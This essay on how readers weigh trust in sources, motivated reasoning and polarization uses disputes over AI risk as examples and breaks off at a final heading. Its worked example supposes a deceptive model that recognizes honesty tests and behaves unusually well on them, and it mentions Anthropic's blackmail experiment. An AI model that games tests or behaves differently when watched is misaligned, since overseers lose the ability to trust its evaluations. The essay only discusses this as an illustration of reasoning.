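*trust in the source after the report = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)*

Suppose an AI lab reports that one of its models behaves dangerously. Two readers both think there is a 50% chance that the lab is reliable (r = 0.5) and a 50% chance that an unreliable lab would make this report (a = 0.5). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75/0.25, or 3. The readers differ only in what they believed beforehand. The worried reader thought the claim was 80% likely, and the doubtful reader thought it was 10% likely.

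The report makes both readers more confident that the model is dangerous. The worried reader goes from 0.80 to 0.92 and the doubtful reader from 0.10 to 0.25. But the worried reader's trust in the lab rises from 0.50 to 0.62, while the doubtful reader's falls to 0.17.

A reliable lab would make this report only if the claim were true, which the doubtful reader thinks has a 10% chance, whereas an unreliable lab would make it half the time. To this reader, the report therefore looks much more like the work of an unreliable lab. In general, trust in the lab rises when the reader's prior probability that the claim is true (h) is greater than the chance that an unreliable lab would report it (a), and falls when h is less than a.

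The lost trust affects whatever the lab says next. Suppose it makes a second, separate claim, which the doubtful reader again thinks is 10% likely. With trust at 0.17, this report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, and the reader moves from 0.10 to about 0.13. If the worried reader also thought the second claim 10% likely, the same report would take them to 0.32. They would now disagree about a claim on which they had agreed, purely because of what they thought about an earlier one. (When many people update in this way, whole groups can stop listening to each other.)

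Neither reader has made a mistake, given where they started. But the model represents the report as a bare assertion, which is often unrealistic. Collins and colleagues point out that a source may offer its own word as evidence or pass on evidence from elsewhere, as a laboratory does when it sends a doctor a patient's test result. Trust matters in both cases, since a laboratory can mix up its samples. It matters much less when readers can check the relevant facts themselves, as they can when an AI lab publishes its full transcripts and code rather than only a conclusion.

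### Do people reason like this?

Collins and colleagues tested the model with short, everyday claims. In one experiment, 131 people, mostly recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated someone's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim by that person, and then rated the person again. Some claims were ordinary, such as that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others were surprising, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies. Ordinary claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points and surprising claims lowered them by about 1.1.

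When the researchers repeated this with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, ordinary claims again raised trust. Surprising claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to tell whether there was any effect. The model predicts both changes, so these results only partly support it.

A third experiment, with 416 people, was closer to the example of the lab's second claim. Participants read that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, had told someone about a cough remedy and later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. The researchers asked only about Fluentem and never mentioned reliability. Participants found the Fluentem claim more convincing, by about 0.6 points out of 10, if the cough remedy had been an ordinary one.

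This suggests that people carry trust from one claim to the next without prompting. It is less clear whether the ordinary claim helped Michael or the surprising one hurt him, because the comparisons with people who read only about Fluentem were inconclusive. None of the participants knew that the surprising claims were false, so they were reacting to how likely the claims seemed rather than to a record of past errors.

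### What the source stands to gain

In the model so far, an unreliable lab is equally likely to raise an alarm or not. Few people in the AI debate believe this. David Sacks and Richard Seymour both think, for different reasons, that alarming claims serve AI companies. Others think a company would rather keep quiet about a dangerous product. In the model, this is a disagreement about *a*, and it greatly affects how much the doubtful reader should change their mind.

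| Reader | What an unreliable lab would do | Belief in the danger | Trust in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Report danger half the time (a = 0.5) | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.62 |
| Doubtful | Report danger half the time (a = 0.5) | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.17 |
| Doubtful | Usually report danger, because it gains from alarm (a = 0.9) | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.50 → 0.10 |
| Doubtful | Usually stay silent, because it gains from silence (a = 0.1) | 0.10 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

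If the lab gains from silence, one report is enough to make the doubtful reader think the danger is more likely than not. The surprising claim also doesn't lower the reader's trust in the lab, since an unreliable lab would have been just as unlikely to make it. This is why people give special weight to a *claim against interest*, a report that contradicts what its source would be expected to want to say.

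In the row for a lab that gains from alarm, the doubtful reader's belief still almost doubles. Even if an unreliable lab would always report danger, the belief rises from 0.10 to 0.18 because there is an even chance that the lab is reliable. In this model, a suspicious motive can weaken a report, but only a reader who is certain that the lab is unreliable should ignore it.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim goes against its source's interest. A company's report that its own model is dangerous might put off customers but impress investors, or help persuade a government to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A source that understands this may also try to look reluctant. So before using a low value of *a*, a reader needs some idea of which interest matters most to the source, which is often what people are arguing about.

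### Taking a source as evidence for the opposite

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can be is useless. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for sources that are usually wrong. The listener spreads their belief about a source's reliability over a scale from always right to always wrong, and revises it after each report. If they think a source is usually wrong, they should treat what it says as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues call this *anti-reliability*, and give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another.

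For example, a reader may believe that a lab gets questions about danger wrong 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio for a report of danger is then 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. If the reader had thought the danger 10% likely, the report should lower that estimate to about 4.5%.

Treating a lab's warning as evidence that its model is safe requires a much stronger belief than ordinary distrust does. If a lab issues warnings whatever happens, they are uninformative and should not change anyone's beliefs. For a warning to be evidence of safety, the lab would have to issue it more often when its model is safe than when it is dangerous. Someone who calls a warning a sales pitch has given a reason to discount it, but not a reason to believe that the model is safe.

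People sometimes seem to treat sources as anti-reliable, taking their support for a claim as evidence against it. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, 99 people, mostly from the Lund mailing lists, rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. Their ratings rose by 1.8 points out of 10 when the speaker was someone like Michael the nurse, but fell by 0.7 points when it was "Michael, who is a drug addict" or another seemingly unreliable person. The drop was 1.7 points among participants on Mechanical Turk. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable speaker should have made no difference.

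Another possible explanation is that people who first saw a claim with no speaker attached assumed it came from a respectable source. Learning about Michael's addiction would then remove support they had taken for granted, and the rating would fall even if they thought his word was merely worthless. The Fluentem experiment was inconclusive on this point.

### Adding bias to the model

A single scale from always right to always wrong doesn't describe political sources very well. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) describes a hypothetical politician who keeps defending their party's disastrous policies. This politician will praise the party's policies whether they succeed or fail, so a listener who concludes that the politician is usually wrong would mistakenly expect them to criticize a party policy that has worked.

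Their model therefore separates bias from expertise. An impartial expert reports the truth, and an impartial non-expert answers at random. A biased source ignores the truth and supports whatever suits its side. The listener can be unsure how biased the source is, which side it is on, and which side a given claim favors. Bovens and Hartmann's *a* can stand for a bias toward one answer, but the listener has to set its value for each claim. In the newer model, that value follows from whether the claim suits the source. A listener might then distrust a lab's praise of its own product but find its criticism of that product persuasive.

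Young and de-Wit tested the model on 145 British people, after excluding 79 who failed attention or memory checks. Participants read conversations set in an invented democracy, in which James tells Anne that someone has called a new government policy beneficial or damaging. That person is either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and may support the government, support the opposition or be neutral. Participants then said how confident Anne should now be that the policy was good.

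Participants gave more weight to people who spoke against their own side than to people who supported it, as the model predicts. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, among others, had found the same thing earlier. The model's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in average answers across conditions and correlated at 0.61 with individual answers. The model slightly underestimated how much credit people would give to a claim made against the speaker's own interest.

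A second, preregistered study had 724 participants, who first learned what neutral experts had found about a tax policy and then saw a headline about it from a newspaper called *The Enquirer*. Later they saw the newspaper's headline about a crime policy. This second headline was about 11 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when the newspaper had praised the government once and criticized it once than when it had taken the same side twice. The model had predicted an increase of only 3 points. The larger effect is encouraging for any source that publishes results on both sides of a question.

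The model was less accurate at predicting what people would think of the newspaper itself. Its predictions of how biased people would find *The Enquirer* had a correlation of only 0.16 with their answers. It also predicted that the newspaper's second headline would be more persuasive if the experts' evidence had supported the first one, but Young and de-Wit found no significant effect. So the evidence that people carry trust over from one claim to another is mixed.

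All of these sources were fictional, and participants in Young and de-Wit's studies judged what somebody else should believe. The researchers chose this design to test the model without the influence of party loyalty. People may be much less careful when they judge a real AI company that they already admire or despise.

### Counting implausibility twice

In these models, a listener can reasonably distrust a source because its claim is implausible. It is easy to then make the mistake of using that distrust to discount the same claim again. Hsiaw and Cheng call this *pre-screening* in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*. A pre-screener uses what an expert says to judge the expert's credibility, then uses that judgment, as if they had known it all along, to decide how much weight to give the same statement.

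If an unreliable lab would report danger half the time, the doubtful reader should end up with a belief of 0.25 and trust of 0.17. A pre-screener mistakenly uses the report twice, first to lower trust to 0.17 and then to recalculate the belief from 0.10 with that lower trust. The result is 0.13, so most of the report's effect is lost. That figure was correct for the lab's second claim, because the first claim was by then earlier evidence about the lab.

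The worried reader can make the same mistake in the other direction by using the increased trust of 0.62 to weigh the report again. This takes them to 0.94 instead of the correct 0.92. Their error is smaller, but together the two errors leave the readers 0.81 apart instead of 0.67.

A reader who finds a lab's claim absurd may conclude that the lab is careless, and then ignore the claim because the lab is careless. This discounts the claim twice for being absurd, and the reader has still not looked at the experiment. The mistake is tempting because each step sounds sensible. The first is a fair inference if the claim really is that unlikely, and the second would be fair if the reader had learned about the carelessness from another source, such as errors in the lab's earlier work. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that disagreements that begin this way can last a long time, because first impressions of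 an expert's credibility persist and too little trust is difficult to undo.

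## Telling motivated reasoning from an honest difference in priors

Suppose two readers dismiss Anthropic's blackmail experiment. One owns shares in AI companies and wants the result to be wrong, while the other has no stake but believes that Anthropic exaggerates danger. Both call the set-up contrived, and neither changes their mind much. An observer can't tell from their comments, or from how far their beliefs moved, which of them is reasoning toward a conclusion they want. Motivated reasoning and an honest difference in priors are *observationally equivalent* here, meaning that they predict the same behavior.

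This equivalence problem affects much of the research on motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, reviewed studies of why Democrats and Republicans disagree about the causes of climate change. A common explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their existing beliefs. They argued that the findings could be explained equally well if people want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. Someone who distrusts climate scientists will discount their reports even if they want to know the truth.

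Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, traced the problem to experimental design. Random assignment shows what caused a difference between groups only if their treatment differed in just one respect. When a researcher reverses a study's result to make it less welcome to some readers, the result also becomes less plausible to them. Changing the source from a Democrat to a Republican also changes how reliable the source seems. The 51 experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined used these methods, which supports Baron and Jost's objection that the results could reflect unbiased people with different priors.

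An honest prior can still be a bad one. A person may have come to distrust climate scientists years ago because they disliked the scientists' findings. They can now update correctly on new evidence and still be wrong because they started from that distrust.

### How two unbiased people can move apart

Opposite reactions to the same evidence seem especially suspicious, because two people who agree on the likelihood ratio should update their beliefs in the same direction. But Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two people can rationally update in opposite directions when the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about.

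For example, suppose an AI model gets a perfect score on a test of honesty. Ana thought beforehand that there was a 40% chance that the model was deceptive, and Ben thought there was a 60% chance. They agree on how often each kind of model would get a perfect score:

| | Deceptive model | Honest model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cannot recognize a test | 10% | 60% |
| Can recognize a test | 90% | 60% |

An honest model sometimes misbehaves by accident. A deceptive one usually gives itself away if it can't recognize a test, but behaves unusually well if it can. Ana puts the chance that this model can recognize tests at 10%, and Ben puts it at 90%. Both assume that this ability is unrelated to whether the model is deceptive.

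Ana therefore expects a deceptive model to get a perfect score 18% of the time (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). An honest model would do so 60% of the time, so her likelihood ratio is 0.3, and her belief that the model is deceptive falls from 40% to 17%. Ben expects a deceptive model to get a perfect score 82% of the time, so his likelihood ratio is about 1.37, and his belief rises from 60% to 67%. The gap between their beliefs grows from 20 points to about 50.

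Ben has only applied Bayes' rule to different background beliefs, though Ana may think he would treat any result as bad news. They would do better to argue about whether the model can recognize tests, which researchers can investigate. If Ben learned that it can't and still took the perfect score as a bad sign, he could no longer justify that conclusion by his background beliefs.

### Is it reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely?

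In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly partly defended people who look harder for flaws in evidence they don't like. How strongly a study supports a claim depends on what other explanations the reader knows about. Someone who spends an hour on an unwelcome study may find another explanation for its result. They should then be less convinced by the study, whatever made them look for that explanation.

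It also makes sense to spend more time on results that don't fit expectations. A chemist checks the instrument after an unexpected reading, but isn't expected to take the same care over every routine one. Kelly's reader isn't a dogmatist, because they examine the evidence against their view instead of ignoring it.

Reading unwelcome studies more closely than welcome ones can bias a reader's conclusion even if every rejection is correct. Suppose there are five studies on each side, all with a serious flaw, and the reader finds the flaw four times out of five when reading closely but only once in five when reading quickly. If the reader closely examines only the unwelcome studies, they will typically reject four of those and one of the welcome ones, leaving four welcome studies against one unwelcome. If each remaining study doubles the odds in favor of its side, the reader will go from even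 odds to 8 to 1 for the welcome side, although the evidence was balanced.

So Kelly's argument justifies rejecting a particular flawed study, but not the confidence that comes from counting the remaining studies. A reader who knows they skimmed the four studies that supported their view should expect most of them to have flaws too.

### Tests that can help

Researchers can keep a study's method the same and reverse its result, as Koehler did in an experiment on parapsychologists and their critics. This shows whether people's judgment of the study depends on its result but, as Tappin and colleagues argued, not why it does.

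An experimenter can get around that objection by first asking people for an estimate they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, such as how many jobs AI has eliminated. They then receive a message that the true number is higher, and have to guess whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. Since they thought higher and lower were equally likely, the message should give them no evidence about the source. If they trust the message more when it suits their politics, a difference in priors can't easily explain that. Economists who tried this with American political topics found that people did trust messages more when they suited their politics.

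Another test keeps the text the same and changes the source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that did this with AI systems. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the strength of a national security argument at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil rights argument at 0.74 and 0.72 respectively, so a general preference for College Republicans can't explain the pattern. Loi suggests that the national security argument got a low rating under CODEPINK's name partly because it didn't fit what one would expect the group to say. GPT-6 Sol has no salary or party membership to protect, so this kind of bias may not require a personal stake, although the model could have learned it from biased human writing.

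Loi thinks people and AI systems should consider the source when nobody can check a claim directly. But an argument's quality doesn't depend on whether CODEPINK would make it. Swapping the source is therefore most revealing when the argument includes all the evidence needed to judge it, as a mathematical proof does.

Paying people for accuracy can show whether they believe what they say. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics, apparently because some participants had been giving answers that flattered their party. But people who sincerely distrust a source and people who have talked themselves into a conclusion both believe their answers, so neither group has a reason to change them for money. A failure to respond to payment therefore does little to distinguish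 the two. Money made no difference in the experiment by Colombo and colleagues on morally offensive findings.

Asking people before a result is known what would change their minds also helps. A person with an honest low prior can usually name something. If that result arrives and they raise an objection they never mentioned, that is some reason for suspicion, though real flaws sometimes show up only in the finished study. Stating probabilities can also show that people disagree less than they seem to. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was struck in 2022 by the bets that Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander had made about AI in 2030, in which their probabilities were much closer than their rhetoric.

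Past forecasts can also help distinguish motivated reasoning from an honest difference in priors. In a comment reproduced in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it absurd that human-level AI might simply emerge once computers were powerful enough. When he wrote the comment, he was taking the possibility seriously and had decided to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. A failed forecast doesn't show that someone believed what they wanted to believe. Repeated errors in the same direction, with no change of approach, are more suspicious, and whatever their cause, they are a good reason to give that person's prior less weight.

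### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

Even if one of these tests shows that someone is biased, their conclusion may be correct. Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. C. S. Lewis described a common version in the 1940s and named it "Bulverism" after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. The boy decides that he doesn't need to refute opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

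Lewis answered by imagining a man who believes he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his sums. His wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong, because they may then help explain the error.

People who disagree about AI's prospects can still dismiss the same claim because of its source. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects AI to bring "the most magical age in human history" and tells readers that everyone selling the story of doom "is selling you something". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". AI could still kill everyone even if both are right about where the story came from.

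In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks AI insiders who warn of extinction are sincere, but that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He adds that nearly the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning. This overlap doesn't make them wrong, but they may have influenced one another, in which case a hundred of them agreeing is weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching the same view independently.

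A source's interests are still relevant when readers have to take its word for something, as with a drug company's unpublished trials. But readers can also test whether interests explain a belief. Alexander tests the claim that AI companies invented the danger of AI for profit by asking whether people without the financial interest share the belief, and whether the believers held it before they had the interest. On the first question, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These are sensible checks for a financial motive, but they don't test other explanations, such as the influence of a shared community.

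### Motive stories work in both directions

An online discussion of an essay by the founders of Mechanize shows how little these stories can settle. The company hopes to enable the automation of all valuable work, and its founders had criticized the argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. One commenter called their arguments reasonable but had trouble reading them in good faith because the company stood to profit from faster AI development.

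Another commenter pointed out that the same suspicion applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction. The commenter said that MIRI paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000, and that both could lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low. Others replied that these salaries were ordinary for the AI industry, and that a founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire if the company succeeded.

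One of Mechanize's founders answered that he had formed his views before he had much to gain from them, and that friends and colleagues influence people more than money does. Yudkowsky said that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. These replies are some evidence against simple greed. But as another participant observed, motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and people may give up a lot to keep believing in what they do.

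The two sides may not have equally strong incentives, because the amounts of money differ. Still, if Mechanize's founders have reason to play down the danger and MIRI's staff have reason to play it up, then whether or not AI is dangerous, each side will say roughly what it says now. The likelihood ratio of their opinions alone is then close to 1, so readers have to evaluate the arguments.

### The open letters between Pinker and Alexander

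In September 2026, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI might kill everyone, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thought such debates reward cheap shots, and said bets should be about verifiable predictions, not persuading an audience. Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and replied in writing in October. Pinker answered at much greater length in November. Their letters mix arguments about AI, disputes about old forecasts and complaints about each other's conduct, which need to be treated separately.

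Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He argues that if GPT-9 is more intelligent still, AI will at some point overtake people, and that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of that. He also notes that the AI models best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, which suggests that their abilities improve together.

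Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI can keep becoming more capable in general, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. In 2022, Aaronson imagined an AI Einstein that thought a thousand times faster than the original, and Pinker replied that it would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Alexander cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign of progress. The solution is impressive evidence of reasoning ability, but mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory results, so it is weaker evidence about how fast AI could advance medicine or physics.

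Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it implausible at each stage that AI would become more intelligent. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making the blunders that Marcus had found in GPT-3, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He was wrong about blunders of that kind. But in the same essay he admitted that existing models had already refuted his intuitions about what such systems could do.

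Alexander's evidence from 2023 is weaker. He quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but in the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker goes on to say "but it will improve". Pinker also expected blunders to become less common. The omission matters to Alexander's accusation because Pinker did not deny that AI would get better.

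Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but by at least one measure it has. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites measurements of the longest software tasks that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Williams counts Pinker among the "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is advancing quickly but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. One reason for such doubt is that changes on this scale are rare. Pinker's forecasts could therefore come from a low prior rather than a wish to be reassured.

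Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI kills nearly everyone in one of the endings. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that the scenario's writers called 2027 their most likely year, which was then only about six weeks away. This is a fair challenge to a public forecast, but an uneventful 2027 wouldn't refute it, because the most likely single year can still be unlikely overall. Pinker acknowledges that the writers' median estimates were later than 2027, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

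Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange, Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". They are hard to test. If Alexander says one in four and Pinker says almost zero, Alexander gives humanity a 75% chance of survival and Pinker gives it nearly 100%. Survival would favor Pinker by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and after extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year are much better suited to a bet.

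Alexander says Pinker has made or promoted personal attacks on people who fear AI, including claims that they are paranoid and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker denies attacking Alexander personally. He stands by calling most doom scenarios preposterous, and says criticizing an idea is different from criticizing a person.

That distinction is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who worry about AI of piling one dubious assumption on another. This is a real argument, because ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being true, and anyone can check whether the case for danger needs all those steps. But he also said that these people shared a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts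 of the Rationality and effective altruism communities, and their membership has no bearing on whether the steps are true.

Alexander is harsher, calling Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and saying that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. He does at least follow the order Lewis recommended, arguing that Pinker's forecasts were wrong before calling him stubborn. If Pinker has treated AI safety advocates unfairly, he owes them an apology, but his unfairness doesn't make AI more dangerous. Alexander once gave better advice, in a passage collected on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*. He told readers who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI to stop worrying about respect and evaluate his arguments one at a time.

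## How mutual distrust keeps two groups apart

A reader who discounts one report from a lab may lose little. But if many people discount whatever they hear from those who disagree with them, a group can stay divided for decades, even when everyone in it is honest and wants the right answer.

### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) opens with a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that often responds well to a short course of antibiotics. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the 1970s. Some patients still have pain, fatigue and trouble thinking long after treatment. "Lyme-literate" doctors believe the infection persists in these patients and give them antibiotics for much longer. Most doctors, including Steere, blame damage from the earlier infection, or other illnesses. By the 1990s Steere was receiving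 death threats from patients.

Both sides can point to evidence. Macaques and some other animals still test positive after intensive antibiotics, but randomized trials in people found that long-term treatment didn't help. Each side also has a reason to ignore the other. Mainstream doctors think the Lyme-literate ones are quacks, and Lyme-literate doctors think industry interests have swayed Steere and his collaborators. Yet most of the doctors on both sides seem to want to find out what is wrong with these patients and help them.

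### A simulation with honest doctors

O'Connor and Weatherall used a computer simulation to see whether distrust alone could cause such a split. The simulation can be read as doctors choosing between two treatments. The old treatment works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.

Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give their patients the new treatment. The rest use the old one and learn nothing from it, because everyone already knows its success rate. All the doctors then see all the results and update their beliefs.

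If they trust each other completely, they always end up agreeing. Usually they settle on the better treatment, but sometimes a run of unlucky results convinces everyone that it's worse, and nobody tries it again.

Now suppose that Ian reports some results to Jill, who isn't sure they are real. She can't apply Bayes' rule as if she had seen them herself. *Jeffrey's rule*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, tells her to average the two beliefs she might end up with:

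*new belief = q × (belief if the results are real) + (1 − q) × (belief if they are not)*

Here *q* is Jill's confidence that the results are real. O'Connor and Weatherall assume that it depends on how far apart her and Ian's beliefs are:

*q = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)*

The distance between Jill's and Ian's beliefs is *d*, and *m* sets how quickly distrust grows with that distance. Jill assigns Ian's results a probability of *p* before he reports them and *q* afterward. If their beliefs match exactly, *q* is 1 and she accepts his results. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, *q* equals *p*, so his report has no effect on her.

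Together, the two formulas imply that Jill moves only a fraction, 1 − *m* × *d*, of the way toward the belief she would have if she trusted Ian fully. If *m* × *d* is more than 1, she doesn't move at all.

For example, let *m* be 2, so that Jill ignores anyone whose belief is at least 0.5 away from hers. Both doctors know that the new treatment works for either 60% or 40% of patients. Ian's belief that it is better is 0.6, and Jill's is 0.2. Ian tries it on ten patients and seven recover, which is about five times as likely if the treatment works for 60% of patients as if it works for 40%. His belief rises to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, hers would rise to 0.56 and she would start using the treatment. But their beliefs were 0.4 apart before the trial, so she moves only a fifth of the way from 0.2 to 0.56, to 0.27.

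Both doctors are now closer to the truth, but the gap between their beliefs has grown from 0.4 to 0.61. Jill will ignore Ian's next report, however many of his patients recover. In a larger group, doctors with views between theirs could still influence her, but as those doctors become convinced that the new treatment works, their views also tend to move too far from hers for her to listen.

At a given distance, Jill discounts Ian's results by the same rule whether they are good or bad for the new treatment, so she isn't favoring findings that suit her views.

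### How often the groups split

O'Connor and Weatherall ran this simulation with groups of 2 to 20 doctors and many combinations of settings. The doctors split permanently in half of the runs, agreed on the better treatment in 40% and agreed on the worse one in 10%. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the results depend on the settings. A run counts as a split even if only one doctor permanently holds out.

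The effect of distrust is more reliable. As *m* rises, groups split more often and more doctors end up with the false belief. Splits are less common when the new treatment is much better than the old one, but nearly every group still splits if distrust is strong enough.

A permanent split requires some doctors to ignore others completely. When *m* is 1, even the most distant doctors still influence each other a little, and the group always agrees eventually, although it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. When *m* is 1.1, a doctor at 0.04 learns nothing from one at 0.99, so a split can last. By the same logic, an AI skeptic who gives a lab's experiments very little weight could eventually change their mind if the results kept supporting the same conclusion, but the experiments would never persuade a skeptic who gives them no weight.

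In another version, doctors treat reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite, as some people seemed to do in the experiments by Collins and colleagues. Groups then split slightly more often, and more doctors usually end up wrong.

The doctors who doubt the new treatment never test it, so they end up ignoring the people who produce the evidence. Something similar could happen with AI, since people who worry about a danger are probably more likely to run experiments on it. But Jill is wrong only because O'Connor and Weatherall built the simulation so that the new treatment is better, so we can't use it to determine which side of the AI debate is in her position.

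### Why unrelated opinions go together

In the United States, people who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses few risks. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) show in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* that distrust could produce such a pattern without ideology, which is the usual explanation.

Each simulated agent had two unrelated questions to answer, and trust between agents depended on how far apart their beliefs were on both. Suppose *m* is 2 and two agents are 0.3 apart on the first question. If that were the only question, they would still learn from each other. But if they are also 0.6 apart on the second, the combined distance is √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67, and they stop learning from each other about either question.

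In one set of simulations, the agents had already split over one question, as people might over vaccines, before they considered a second, such as whether genetically modified crops are safe. Agents listened more to their own camp, so opinions on the second question tended to divide along the same line as the first. Chance determined which camp ended up with which answer. The first split could also be between political parties, even if they had no position on crops.

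Opinions also became correlated when agents started with random beliefs on both questions, and when there were three questions. Very strong distrust weakened the correlation because it split groups into four camps, one for each combination of answers. Agents generally held fewer true beliefs as distrust increased.

People's opinions on different questions about AI are also correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes two clusters of beliefs among AI experts, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. This is weak evidence of factions, because the beliefs in each cluster are logically connected. Someone who expects AI to have no goals of its own has a reason to think catastrophe unlikely. It would be stronger evidence if people's views on whether language models can reason predicted their views on how much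 water data centers use.

### Agents that have no motives

In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, agents start with different beliefs. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) starts every agent with a 50% degree of belief in a single claim. These agents have no feelings, loyalties or financial interests. They occasionally receive evidence from the world, which is right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the simulation. Agents who become confident enough sometimes tell their neighbors that the claim is true or false.

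Some agents trust a source more when it says something they find plausible and less when it doesn't. Others always assume that every source is right 66% of the time. Each agent has a "shadow" that receives the same evidence from the world but never communicates, which let Hahn and colleagues separate the effects of trust from those of communication.

A group counted as polarized if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that it was false. Shadows, which did not communicate, never polarized when their trust was fixed but sometimes did when they revised it. Communication made polarization more common among both kinds of agent, and its combined effect with revised trust could be larger than their separate effects would suggest. Larger networks made polarization worse.

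Distrust isn't necessary for a split, because agents can split even when their trust is fixed and they can't come to distrust anybody. They mistakenly treat their neighbors as independent sources, so they count the same piece of evidence several times if it reaches them through several neighbors. An unlucky cluster of agents can convince itself of something false this way.

Talking made agents more accurate when the evidence from the world was good and less accurate when it was poor. Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

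The agents that revise their trust might well look like motivated reasoners, since they discount evidence against their views and can even take it as support. Hahn and colleagues conclude that neither this behavior nor a polarized society is enough to show motivated reasoning. Ideally, they would want direct evidence of emotion. Kunda's caffeine experiment provides a different kind of extra evidence, because heavy and light coffee drinkers responded differently to the warning only among women, whom it threatened.

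### What the simulations leave out

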